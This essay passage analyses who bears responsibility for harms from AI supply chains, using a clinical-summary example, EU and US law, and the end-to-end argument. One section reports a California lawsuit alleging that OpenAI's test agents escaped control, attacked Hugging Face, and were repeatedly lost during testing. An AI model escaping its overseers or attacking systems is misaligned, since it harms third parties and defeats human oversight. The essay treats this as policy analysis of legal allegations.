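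Other research is consistent with the interviews. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers committed to preventing harm still left the main responsibility to users. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews the literature and lists perceived neutrality and modularity among four common barriers to responsible work on AI.

Another study, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), examined a project whose harmful uses were much harder to overlook. Its developers were building a free tool for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. Most deepfakes online are pornography of women who never consented, as Widder wrote in *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (Stack Overflow, 2022).

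The software engineer Coraline Ada Ehmke sorts the developers' justifications into four arguments. One is an appeal to "freedom zero", the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The others are an appeal to openness, the claim that technology is just a hammer, and the claim that the technology was inevitable anyway. Only the hammer argument is a claim that the tool is value-neutral. A developer who gave it up could still use the other three, so persuading developers that their tools aren't neutral might change very little in practice.

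The appeal to freedom is somewhat persuasive when applied to licences. The Free Software Foundation argues that even a licence term against torture would be unenforceable, and developers who wrote their ethics into licences would disagree about meat production and war. But developers can make misuse harder without changing the licence. One person Widder and Nafus interviewed said his team had removed parts of its tooling that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies whose it is. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work.

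Widder also distinguishes between harms caused by how developers build a tool and harms caused by how people use it, in the Open Source Initiative podcast interview *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*. He argues that open code helps outsiders find faults in how a tool works but reduces accountability for its use.

### Control without liability

Anyone who inherits safety work needs to understand the system and be able to change it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why small customers often can do neither. They mainly discuss models that a provider runs on its own computers and rents out. Each company in such a chain has what they call an "accountability horizon", meaning that it knows about the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with, but little about anyone further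 away.

A customer may also rely on the provider for a feature essential to its business, while a provider with many customers hardly needs any one of them. Such a provider can therefore offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract in which it disclaims liability for what happens through its service but keeps the right to change or withdraw that service at will.

Suppose the four-person firm had rented its model instead of downloading it. The provider updates the model, and the summaries start to leave out allergies. The firm may not know about the change. If it finds out, it can't inspect the new model and may have no way to keep the old one. The provider controls the model throughout, so "neutral" is a poor description of its position.

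A firm that downloads an open-weights model can keep the version it tested, which gives it more control than it would have over a hosted model, but it may still lack the staff and money to test that version properly. The claim that deployers lack the means therefore applies differently to hosted and downloaded models.

The accountability horizon also limits what providers can see, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both production and deployment to assess the risks reliably. So small deployers often lack the means to make a product safe, but providers may lack some of those means too.

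### Where blame and losses settle

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for a failure in a highly automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Elish argued that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power.

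In the allergy case, the doctor who approved the summary is the obvious crumple zone. She may have had only a few seconds to compare it with the notes, after seeing hundreds of correct summaries. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review AI output may eventually rubber-stamp it. An approval step can be a safeguard, but it can also decide in advance who will take the blame. It protects the patient only if the doctor has the time and information to disagree with the tool.

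*No One to Blame* (2026) also lists the transfer of responsibility to end users among nine conditions that prevent anyone from being held to account for AI. But blame is only one kind of loss, and companies can also suffer for faults elsewhere in the chain, as in the sepsis example. One of Widder and Nafus's participants led the technical work at a small virtual-reality business that depended on Facebook's headsets and store. He didn't trust Facebook and said his company was building its foundation "on sand".

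The deepfake project is the clearest example of a burden on bystanders. The women in the videos never chose the tool, had no contract with its developers and gained nothing from it. Figures on who bears such losses are scarce. Hopkins and colleagues cite FBI complaint data in which people over 60 suffered 58 percent of the losses, nearly $770 million. These data suggest that online crime hits older people hard, but they don't show how much of the money those victims would have kept if AI developers had behaved differently.

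### Ability, values and fault

The moral premise has a basis in political philosophy. David Miller (not Boaz Miller, who made the argument about benches) has examined the idea that people who are able to put something right have a duty to do so, often called the ability or capacity principle. If a child is drowning and only one person on the bank can swim, she has a duty to go in, even if she had nothing to do with the accident.

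David Miller treats ability as one ground for responsibility among several, along with having caused the harm and being to blame for it. That seems right, because a principle based on ability alone would excuse careless people whenever someone more capable was nearby. The ability principle also differs from the least-cost-avoider rule, which applies whether or not a party can easily afford to prevent the harm.

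In the case of the missing allergy, the ability principle would make the model's developer responsible for testing for omissions in clinical text, if it has the staff, and the firm responsible for building the approval step. Whoever has the money, perhaps an insurer, would compensate the patient. The principle doesn't automatically assign every duty to companies upstream.

None of this depends on whether the model is value-neutral. A maker can be careful or careless with either kind of technology:

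| | Careful maker | Careless maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Value-neutral technology** | A sound rope that a burglar uses to climb a wall | A climbing rope with a flaw that its maker never checked for |
| **Value-laden technology** | A well-built sea dike, which exists to keep people safe | A camera whose maker never tried it on dark-skinned faces |

People who think no technology embodies values would move the dike and the camera into the top row, but that would not change what their makers did. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the maker of a neutral tool has no duties, or that the maker of a value-laden one has done something wrong.

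Both of Pitt's critics recognise part of this. Boaz Miller accepts that engineers who expect people to misuse a neutral tool have a reason not to build it, though a weaker one than if the tool itself embodied evil, because they must also weigh its good uses. Heyndels argues that designers can be responsible for harm they never intended, because they are sometimes to blame for their ignorance. He thinks people who create new technology for many users have a particularly heavy responsibility to consider what might go wrong.

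Pitt worried that people who deny that technology is neutral would blame machines for their own actions. Miller answers that claiming neutrality also lets people evade responsibility, as weapons companies do when they say that they merely supply neutral tools.

### Banks, hospitals and governments

One objection is that many deployers aren't weak. A large bank has the money to do the safety work, and it can hire its own testers, negotiate its contracts and switch providers. Cobbe and colleagues say that providers use standard-form contracts "at least for smaller clients", so larger clients may be able to get better terms.

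Even a regulated company with plenty of money may be unaware of risks that others built into its AI, and Reed and colleagues give three reasons why. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact in use. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company primarily responsible, but they also want regulation to recognise what developers and integrators contributed.

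Bystanders are also better protected when the deployer is rich. A patient injured by a large hospital's tool suffers just as much as one injured by the four-person firm's, but can sue a defendant that is able to pay. The objection therefore defeats much of the argument as it applies to banks and hospitals, but leaves it largely intact for small firms and the people their products harm.

### The unpaid maintainer

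The upstream party can also be the weakest in the chain. Suppose a volunteer spends her evenings maintaining the framework that the four-person firm uses, and a bank uses it too. The bank finds a fault and wants her to fix it by Friday. If the law made her liable for every product built on her code, she would probably stop publishing it. Here the "as is" licence protects her from companies with far more money than she has.

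The ability principle implies that the bank should do the expensive work. It can read the code, fix the fault and send her the fix so that the four-person firm benefits too. She can't monitor thousands of unknown users or compensate their customers, but she can choose a cautious default when she writes a new feature, or warn of a known danger in the documentation. Her being unpaid is a good reason to ask little of her, but it may still be fair to expect some precautions.

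But a company worth billions can publish a framework under the same licence as the volunteer and disclaim the same responsibilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers look at how a system is released, and notes that who designs it and what information they provide may also affect who should address its risks. A rule based on these factors could treat the volunteer and the company differently even if both call their work open source.

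Moving a duty upstream also doesn't guarantee that it reaches anyone powerful, because a large developer could hand the paperwork for a legal duty to the workers with the least job security. Widder and Nafus found that companies often gave ethics paperwork to contractors. One contractor complained of having to complete work that the team he temporarily joined had left undone.

### Whether missing law does the shifting

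A more serious objection is that the word "neutral" may have very little effect by itself. Cobbe and colleagues recount that in the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that software vendors demanded protection for their property while denying responsibility for it, even when defects directly caused harm. They did this through licences, and needed only law that upheld those licences, not a theory of neutral technology.

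Law alone can shift the burden to customers. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft of the European Union's AI Act because a customer that used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could become responsible for requirements on training and testing. The customer couldn't meet those requirements because it had no access to the provider's systems, while the provider, which had done the training, would face no obligations.

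Where the law does assign a duty, a provider may not escape it by calling itself neutral. In data protection cases, the European Union's top court has held that who actually controls the use of personal data matters more than what a contract says. AI providers still tend to describe themselves in their contracts as "processors", a role with limited duties, even where they use customers' data for their own purposes. Challenging this description takes a lawsuit or an investigation, and a four-person firm is unlikely to try. The description can therefore protect a provider for years, even if a court would reject it.

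The interviews by Widder and Nafus support the claim that developers who see harm as somebody else's concern tend not to treat preventing it as part of their work. They can't separate the effect of calling a product neutral from the effect of the law, because they don't compare developers who use the word with others under the same law. They are also much weaker evidence about legal duties or losses than about the practical work of safety.

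Describing AI as neutral can also influence the law. Perault compared AI to a hammer to persuade lawmakers to leave its development alone. If they agree, the absence of a legal duty will result partly from that description.

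## The case for responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert favours open weights and would normally let developers publish them, but he doesn't think publication ends a developer's responsibility. In *Responsibility follows control*, he assigns responsibility according to who makes each decision, rather than their place in the chain. A model's developer answers for how it tests the model and whether it releases it. A host answers for what it displays about the model's origin and for checking the files. Whoever builds the product answers for its permissions, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

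On this view, responsibility for an accident lies with anyone who could have prevented it by choosing differently, and that may be several people. This holds whether or not the model is neutral.

### Cars, drivers and bars

Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He no longer thinks drug approval is the right approach, because the agency approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose AI model has too many uses. He now prefers the way governments regulate driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, and drivers have to pass a test. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer later hurts someone.

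The bar is the most useful part of the comparison because a bartender can see that a customer is drunk, even if he doesn't know which road the customer will take. Ng's motor manufacturer has no such warning about a buyer. An AI developer that only publishes weights resembles the manufacturer, while one that hosts its model and sees an account send hundreds of suspicious requests is closer to the bartender.

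Buytaert gives product builders a large share of the responsibility because they turn a model's output into action. A model can generate a command to delete a database, but whether it runs depends on the permissions people gave the agent and the access the database allows. A publishing system can also make an agent's deletions reversible.

This works well when an action causes the harm. In the allergy case, the harm came from words missing from a summary. The tool was authorized to write summaries, so no permission setting would have caught the error. The firm could have made the tool compare each summary with the patient's allergy list, but it might not think to do so unless it knew that the model sometimes omits allergies. The developer is better placed to measure how often that happens.

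### When a government may block a release

Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government should have clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause than it already is with closed models and other existing tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country or channel. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud, abuse or ordinary product failure. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

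This two-part test would prevent pointless bans, but it can miss danger that builds up over several releases. Suppose five developers release models one after another, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each release adds little to what is already available, so all five pass the test, even though the fifth model is far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first.

The requirement that a ban reduce the danger also lets each government cite the others as a reason not to act. If American officials expect a Chinese company to publish a similar model, and Chinese officials expect the same of an American company, neither government will think blocking a release helps, even though both countries might be safer if both blocked such releases. The requirement therefore suits a country acting alone better than countries that could agree on a common limit.

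It also depends on somebody having tested the model. Buytaert makes testing the developer's duty, but he doesn't explain how a government would check the results before the weights are public.

### Why GovAI is cautious about rules downstream

If responsibility follows control, people who modify a model should answer for their modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, asks whether the law should regulate these people directly. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes another company's model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) or changes it in other ways, such as by adding software that structures its reasoning or lets it use tools. It does not cover people who use a model as it is. The four-person firm is near the boundary of this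 definition because it built software around the model but did not train it.

There is a good case for regulating those who modify AI models. Research that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's safety training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. Other research they cite compared inexpensive ways to improve a finished model and found that most raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent of what the original training did. A rule that covered only the original developer could therefore miss the decision that made a model dangerous.

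Williams and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about direct duties, partly because there are so many modifiers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. In 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000. A regulator would struggle to supervise them all, and the cost of compliance would fall hardest on startups. Some might leave the market or ignore the rules.

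Expertise is scarce too. A regulator could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. If thousands of small companies had to produce one, there might not be enough qualified people to write them or check them properly.

Supporters' most important reason for tying responsibility to control is that someone who fine-tunes a hosted model may not know that the change has weakened a safeguard. They may also lack the access needed to repair it, even if the law requires them to.

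Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which modifying a model had caused concrete harm. They suggest that the causal link is hard to prove, and that news reports focus on how a system was misused rather than on whether anyone had modified its model. This uncertainty favours light duties, such as registering modified models or reporting incidents, which would also produce better evidence.

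They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and rules that make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification. Governments should add duties for downstream developers only where modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Under the upstream rules, a developer might have to vet its customers, watch for dangerous fine-tuning and withdraw access from people who do it. A developer can do these things when it hosts the model, but not after it publishes the weights. Before publishing the weights, it can still test how easily somebody could make the model dangerous, and leave a margin of safety. For open weights, rules on developers therefore have to apply mostly before release, and there is a stronger case for some duties on modifiers afterwards.

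### Control that is shared, given up or impossible to prove

The main difficulty with Buytaert's principle is that control is often hard to assign, sometimes because two parties had it. If the model's developer could have tested for missing allergies and the firm could have added a check, the principle makes both responsible but doesn't determine each one's share. The US telecommunications agency NTIA asked in its *liability rules and standards* whether some parties should carry a larger share because they are better able to identify and reduce risks. That would often increase a large developer's share, though not for faults that only the firm could have noticed.

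A party can also give up control on purpose. Suppose one company hosts its model and can monitor and repair it, while a competitor publishes its weights and can do neither. If responsibility depended only on present control, the competitor would be less responsible because it had made itself less able to help. Buytaert answers that releasing the weights was itself a choice. This makes the competitor responsible for dangers it could have found before release. The principle gives less guidance about a fault discovered a year later. The competitor can't repair every copy, but it can still publish a warning and a better version.

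Deployers also give up control when they let an agent act without approval. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that deployers who do this can't use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because it is part of the foreseeable risk. They cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

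Control can also be impossible to prove. Blycha and colleagues point out that current agent protocols can show that somebody gave an agent technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person's authority was valid. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company. This would help a patient work out whom to sue, but the patient would also need to know which version of the model the tool used, what instructions it received and what the doctor saw on screen. If the firm kept no logs, the patient may never find out. Unless the law makes companies keep and disclose evidence, a rule based on control could favour the companies that keep the poorest records.

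### Component parts in American law

Courts had to divide responsibility between component makers and the makers of finished products long before AI. Many American courts follow the component-parts rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a component supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable for harm caused by a defect in the finished product if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration caused that defect.

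Suppose a company sells steel chain to a manufacturer of playground swings. If a link breaks because of a hidden crack, the chain company is liable. If the manufacturer uses a sound chain that is too thin for the swing, only the manufacturer is liable. The chain company might also be liable if its engineers helped design the swing, but ordinary technical advice is not enough by itself.

The rule is close to Buytaert's principle, and it would protect many AI developers. A developer that published its weights and had never heard of the four-person firm took no part in designing the tool, so the patient would have to show that the model itself was defective. That is difficult when a model has no particular purpose, because an error rate that hardly matters in summaries of football matches may be unacceptable in a clinic. The developer may also have warned against medical use.

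The rule can also discourage developers from helping. A developer that sends engineers to work on the firm's summaries may take on liability that it could have avoided by ignoring the firm's emails.

American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design proceed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer, because the mother alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

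### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties before any harm occurs, using its own terms. A company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses the system in its work is the "deployer". The four-person firm is therefore a provider, and the doctor's practice is a deployer. The model's developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which is subject to separate rules.

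Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

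A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, doesn't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption spares small developers some paperwork, but it can leave the firm without information it needs, because the firm can't tell from the weights how often the model omits allergies.

*Regulating AI Agents* points out that most of the Act's other duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk. A system may be high-risk because it is intended for an area such as education or the administration of justice, or because it is part of a regulated product. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, write instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee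 the system and keep its logs.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The later date applies to the firm's tool if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For a tool sold before then, the Act may therefore keep requiring more of the company that made the model than of the company that brought it into the clinic.

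Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. The new provider's duties cover only its modification. Most fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the threshold, and Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to become providers. The threshold spares small companies, as GovAI would want, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a modification that uses little computing power can remove a model's safety training.

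Purpose matters more than computing power for high-risk systems. Anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, as does anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under their own name. Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the draft Act for giving these new providers duties they couldn't fulfil without the original provider's help. The final Act requires the original provider to cooperate and share information unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which a single sentence in its terms of use may be enough to do.

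Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The volunteer who maintains the firm's framework would therefore have no obligation to the firm under this provision.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

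The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A firm with no logs might therefore do worse in court than one with good records.

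The maker of a defective component is liable together with the manufacturer of the product. As in the United States, the component's maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. When both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can limit this liability by contract, so the "as is" terms in the model's licence would not affect the patient's claim.

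Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who writes a framework, but a firm that uses the framework in a commercial product is liable for its defects, because the firm chose to include it. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company publishes a model's weights for free to attract customers to its paid services.

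Small software suppliers also have some protection. A manufacturer that has paid compensation can usually try to recover money from the company whose component was defective. But if that company was small when it supplied the software, the two can agree in advance that the manufacturer won't seek recovery. The four-person firm could ask for this when it sells its software to a large manufacturer, but a large model developer could not use the same provision against the firm.

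The directive covers injury and damage to private property and data, and only individuals can claim. A company that loses customers because of a faulty model has to rely on other law. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which could rule out claims for harm caused by a model that escapes during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release. The Commission had withdrawn an earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

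### Open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. For example, manufacturers must normally sell their products with secure defaults, meaning protective settings that apply unless someone turns them off. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

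Open-source stewards face lighter rules. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators can't fine it for breaching these duties. The foundation that looks after an agent protocol could qualify. An individual volunteer can't be a steward, and has no duties if she doesn't supply her software commercially.

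Manufacturers must check the open-source components they use, report any vulnerabilities they find to the maintainer, and share any fixes they have developed. These are roughly the duties that a company relying on a volunteer's code would have under the ability principle, except that they apply to small manufacturers as well as rich ones.

The Act would do little for the patient with the allergy, because her doctor's tool made a mistake without anyone attacking it, and medical devices have their own rules. But the Act shows that lawmakers can place some duties on a foundation without treating it like a company that sells software.

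### What three American bills would require of developers

The three frontier AI proposals before Congress focus on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but that they differ in what they would require before release.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Developer's duty | Who tests the model |
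|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Take part in evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

The MONITOR Act is hardest to reconcile with Buytaert's view because it would routinely require developers to get permission, while he would make the government justify blocking a particular release. The revised FRONTIER Act is closer to his default of letting developers publish, but matches it only partly. Ripon Advance reported that the original version included independent audits and incident reports.

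SAFE would go further by having evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues warn that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

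SAFE's liability for a model's unintended actions goes beyond the component-parts rule because the injured person might not have to find a defect in the model. It could also go beyond Buytaert's principle if a deployer caused the action by carelessly setting an agent's permissions.

Other bills would deal with liability separately. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability, and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". That title could matter to small firms, which often can't negotiate the contracts that limit a supplier's liability.

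Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, a Republican proposal from 2025, went in the other direction. The Independent reported that it would protect AI companies from liability for their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable for errors in their own work. A doctor who uses AI to summarize patient records has the last chance to catch a missing allergy. But she can't learn from a description of the model's general weaknesses which of today's forty summaries is wrong, so the bill might give her more responsibility than control.

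### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

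The state relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on a special law for AI. It argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. These are allegations, and OpenAI can dispute that the attack was foreseeable or that its precautions were inadequate.

Arguing that it supplied a neutral tool would help OpenAI little here, because that defence depends on somebody else having chosen how to use the tool. On the state's account, OpenAI made the models, removed their safeguards, built the test environment and was supposed to watch it, so there was no customer to blame. For the same reason, protection from liability for third parties' conduct, such as the White House recommended, would not obviously apply.

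The case also shows that Buytaert's principle only works if "control" includes control over the test itself. OpenAI had lost control of its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so nobody would be responsible if only control at that moment counted. It makes more sense to ask who decided to run the test and who could have contained it better.

That question is easier to answer for OpenAI's test than for most accidents, because one company held nearly every role. In the doctor's practice, several parties each controlled a part.

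### Who owes what for the missing allergy

Suppose the patient lives in the European Union, and the firm put its tool on the market in January 2027. The parties' main duties would be roughly as follows.

| Party | Duties before the accident | Liability to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Copyright policy and training-data summary; documentation unless the open-source exemption applies; more if the model poses systemic risk | Liable if it supplied the model commercially and the model itself was defective |
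| Volunteer who maintains the framework | None, if she doesn't supply it commercially | None under the Product Liability Directive |
| Four-person firm | High-risk duties only if the tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment and its design changes significantly after those duties start in August 2028 | Liable if the tool was defective, even if the fault came from the model |
| Doctor's practice | High-risk oversight duties only on the same conditions | Depends on national malpractice law |

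Liability then depends largely on what caused the error. If the firm's software cut long notes short and never sent the allergy to the model, the defect would lie in the tool's design, so the firm would be liable and the developer would not. If the model received the whole note and still left out the allergy, the patient could try to show that the model was defective too. She would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised the model for clinical summaries than if it had warned against medical use.

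Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person doesn't shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so the firm couldn't escape liability by blaming the doctor. The doctor might also owe compensation if a reasonably careful colleague would have checked the notes.

In the United States, liability would depend on the state. The component-parts rule would probably protect a developer that supplied a sound model and had no part in building the tool. The firm could be liable for a defective product or for carelessness, and the doctor for malpractice.

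Suppose the patient's losses come to €200,000 and the firm has €20,000 and no insurance. If the model was defective and its developer supplied it commercially, the patient can recover the whole sum from the developer. If the fault was entirely in the firm's software, she can recover only €20,000 from the firm, and unless the doctor was also at fault, she bears the other €180,000. In that case, responsibility has followed control, as Buytaert recommends, but the patient, who had no control, bears most of the loss. Requiring firms that sell clinical tools to carry insurance would protect her without making the developer pay for a mistake it couldn't have prevented.

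## Can safety be provided only at the endpoints

The three positions first disagree on a factual question: can anyone except the people at the point of use make an AI product safe? If nobody else can, it makes little sense to ask a model's developer to do it, however rich the developer is. Internet engineers have had a similar argument for more than forty years about which jobs a network should do and which it should leave to the computers attached to it. Their usual answer, known as the end-to-end argument, favours the computers. Perault drew on this history to argue against rules on AI development.

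### Moving a file without damage

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, begin with a simple job, which is to copy a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damaging it. The transfer has five steps:

1. On A, a transfer program reads the file from the disk.
2. The program passes the file to communication software, which splits it into packets.
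3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Communication software on B unpacks the data and hands it to the other half of the transfer program.
5. That program writes the file to B's disk.

Computer A's disk may return wrong data. Software or a faulty processor may introduce an error while copying the file within a computer's memory. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash partway through the transfer.

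Saltzer and colleagues prefer a single check at the end, because protecting every step separately would require all the software along the way to be correct, including software that other people wrote. Computer A stores the file with a checksum, which is a number calculated from the file's contents. After writing the file to its disk, computer B reads it back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer has succeeded; otherwise, the program starts again.

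Now suppose the network's operator guarantees that every packet arrives intact. B could still corrupt the file while writing it to disk, so the transfer program still needs the final check, which would also have caught the network's errors. The guarantee therefore saves some repeated attempts but doesn't make the final copy more reliable.

The same reasoning applies to other jobs. A network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the program at the other end acted on it, which only that program can confirm. A network can also discard a packet that it accidentally sent twice, but if a user logs in again because nothing seemed to happen, the network handles the two requests as different messages.

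A check in the middle can even do harm if people misunderstand what it covers. At MIT, the gateways that joined several local networks checked each packet as it travelled between gateways. Programmers knew about these checks and assumed that the network was reliable. But the checks did not protect data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. A small firm could make the same mistake with a model if its developer had tested it for safety but didn't explain which dangers the tests covered.

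### Partial help, and who counts as an end

Saltzer and colleagues still conclude that some reliability inside the network is well worth having, though it needn't be perfect. They consider a network that loses one packet in every hundred. A file of 100 packets would arrive complete only about 37 percent of the time, and a file of 500 packets less than one percent of the time. A program that resent the whole file after each failure would need about 150 attempts, on average, to deliver the larger file.

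How much safety is worth building into infrastructure depends on the drawbacks. A function inside the network burdens every application, including those that don't need it, and the network may have too little information about an application to perform the function efficiently. Saltzer and colleagues mention a compromise that the computer scientist Butler Lampson proposed for operating systems, in which a lower layer may supply a function as long as an application can replace it with its own version. A secure default in an AI framework applies the same idea. It protects deployers who never think about the setting and lets others change it.

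It can also be hard to say who or what the ends are. In a live telephone call, the network should pass on slightly damaged sound at once, because a delay would disrupt the conversation and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone who listens to a recorded message later can't ask, so accuracy matters more than speed. The right design therefore depends on how the sound is used at the far end. For this reason, Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule".

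In the allergy case, the doctor who examined the patient is like the listener on a live call, since she can correct the summary if she reads it straight away. The second doctor, who relies on it later, is like someone listening to a recording. The patient's safety depends on whether the second doctor knows about the allergy when he prescribes penicillin. The four-person firm is closer to that decision than the model's developer is, but it is still an intermediary. Calling a deployer "the endpoint" can therefore make it seem better placed to provide safety than it is.

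### From placing functions to placing responsibility

The 1984 paper was about where designers should put functions and did not discuss who should pay when one fails. According to a memo of the internet engineers' Network Working Group, the paper's argument began as a question of where best not to put functions and later came to include openness, user choice and the ease of launching new services. In a presentation, the network equipment maker Cisco (2001) distinguished a technical version of the argument from a "moral" one, which it summarised in part as "Network bad. Endpoints good".

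In 2001 Blumenthal and Clark's *Rethinking the design of the Internet* described what people had come to see as the internet's philosophy, which included freedom of action, power for users, few controls inside the network and "end-user responsibility for actions undertaken". End-to-end design encouraged this philosophy because it let people install and run whatever software they liked.

But the engineering does not determine who is responsible. Even if only the ends can complete a function, and a network should therefore leave it to them, the people there may lack the skill or the desire to perform it, and it may be unfair to make them pay for it. A network operator can reasonably leave the final file check to the applications and still be at fault for running a gateway it knows is swapping bytes.

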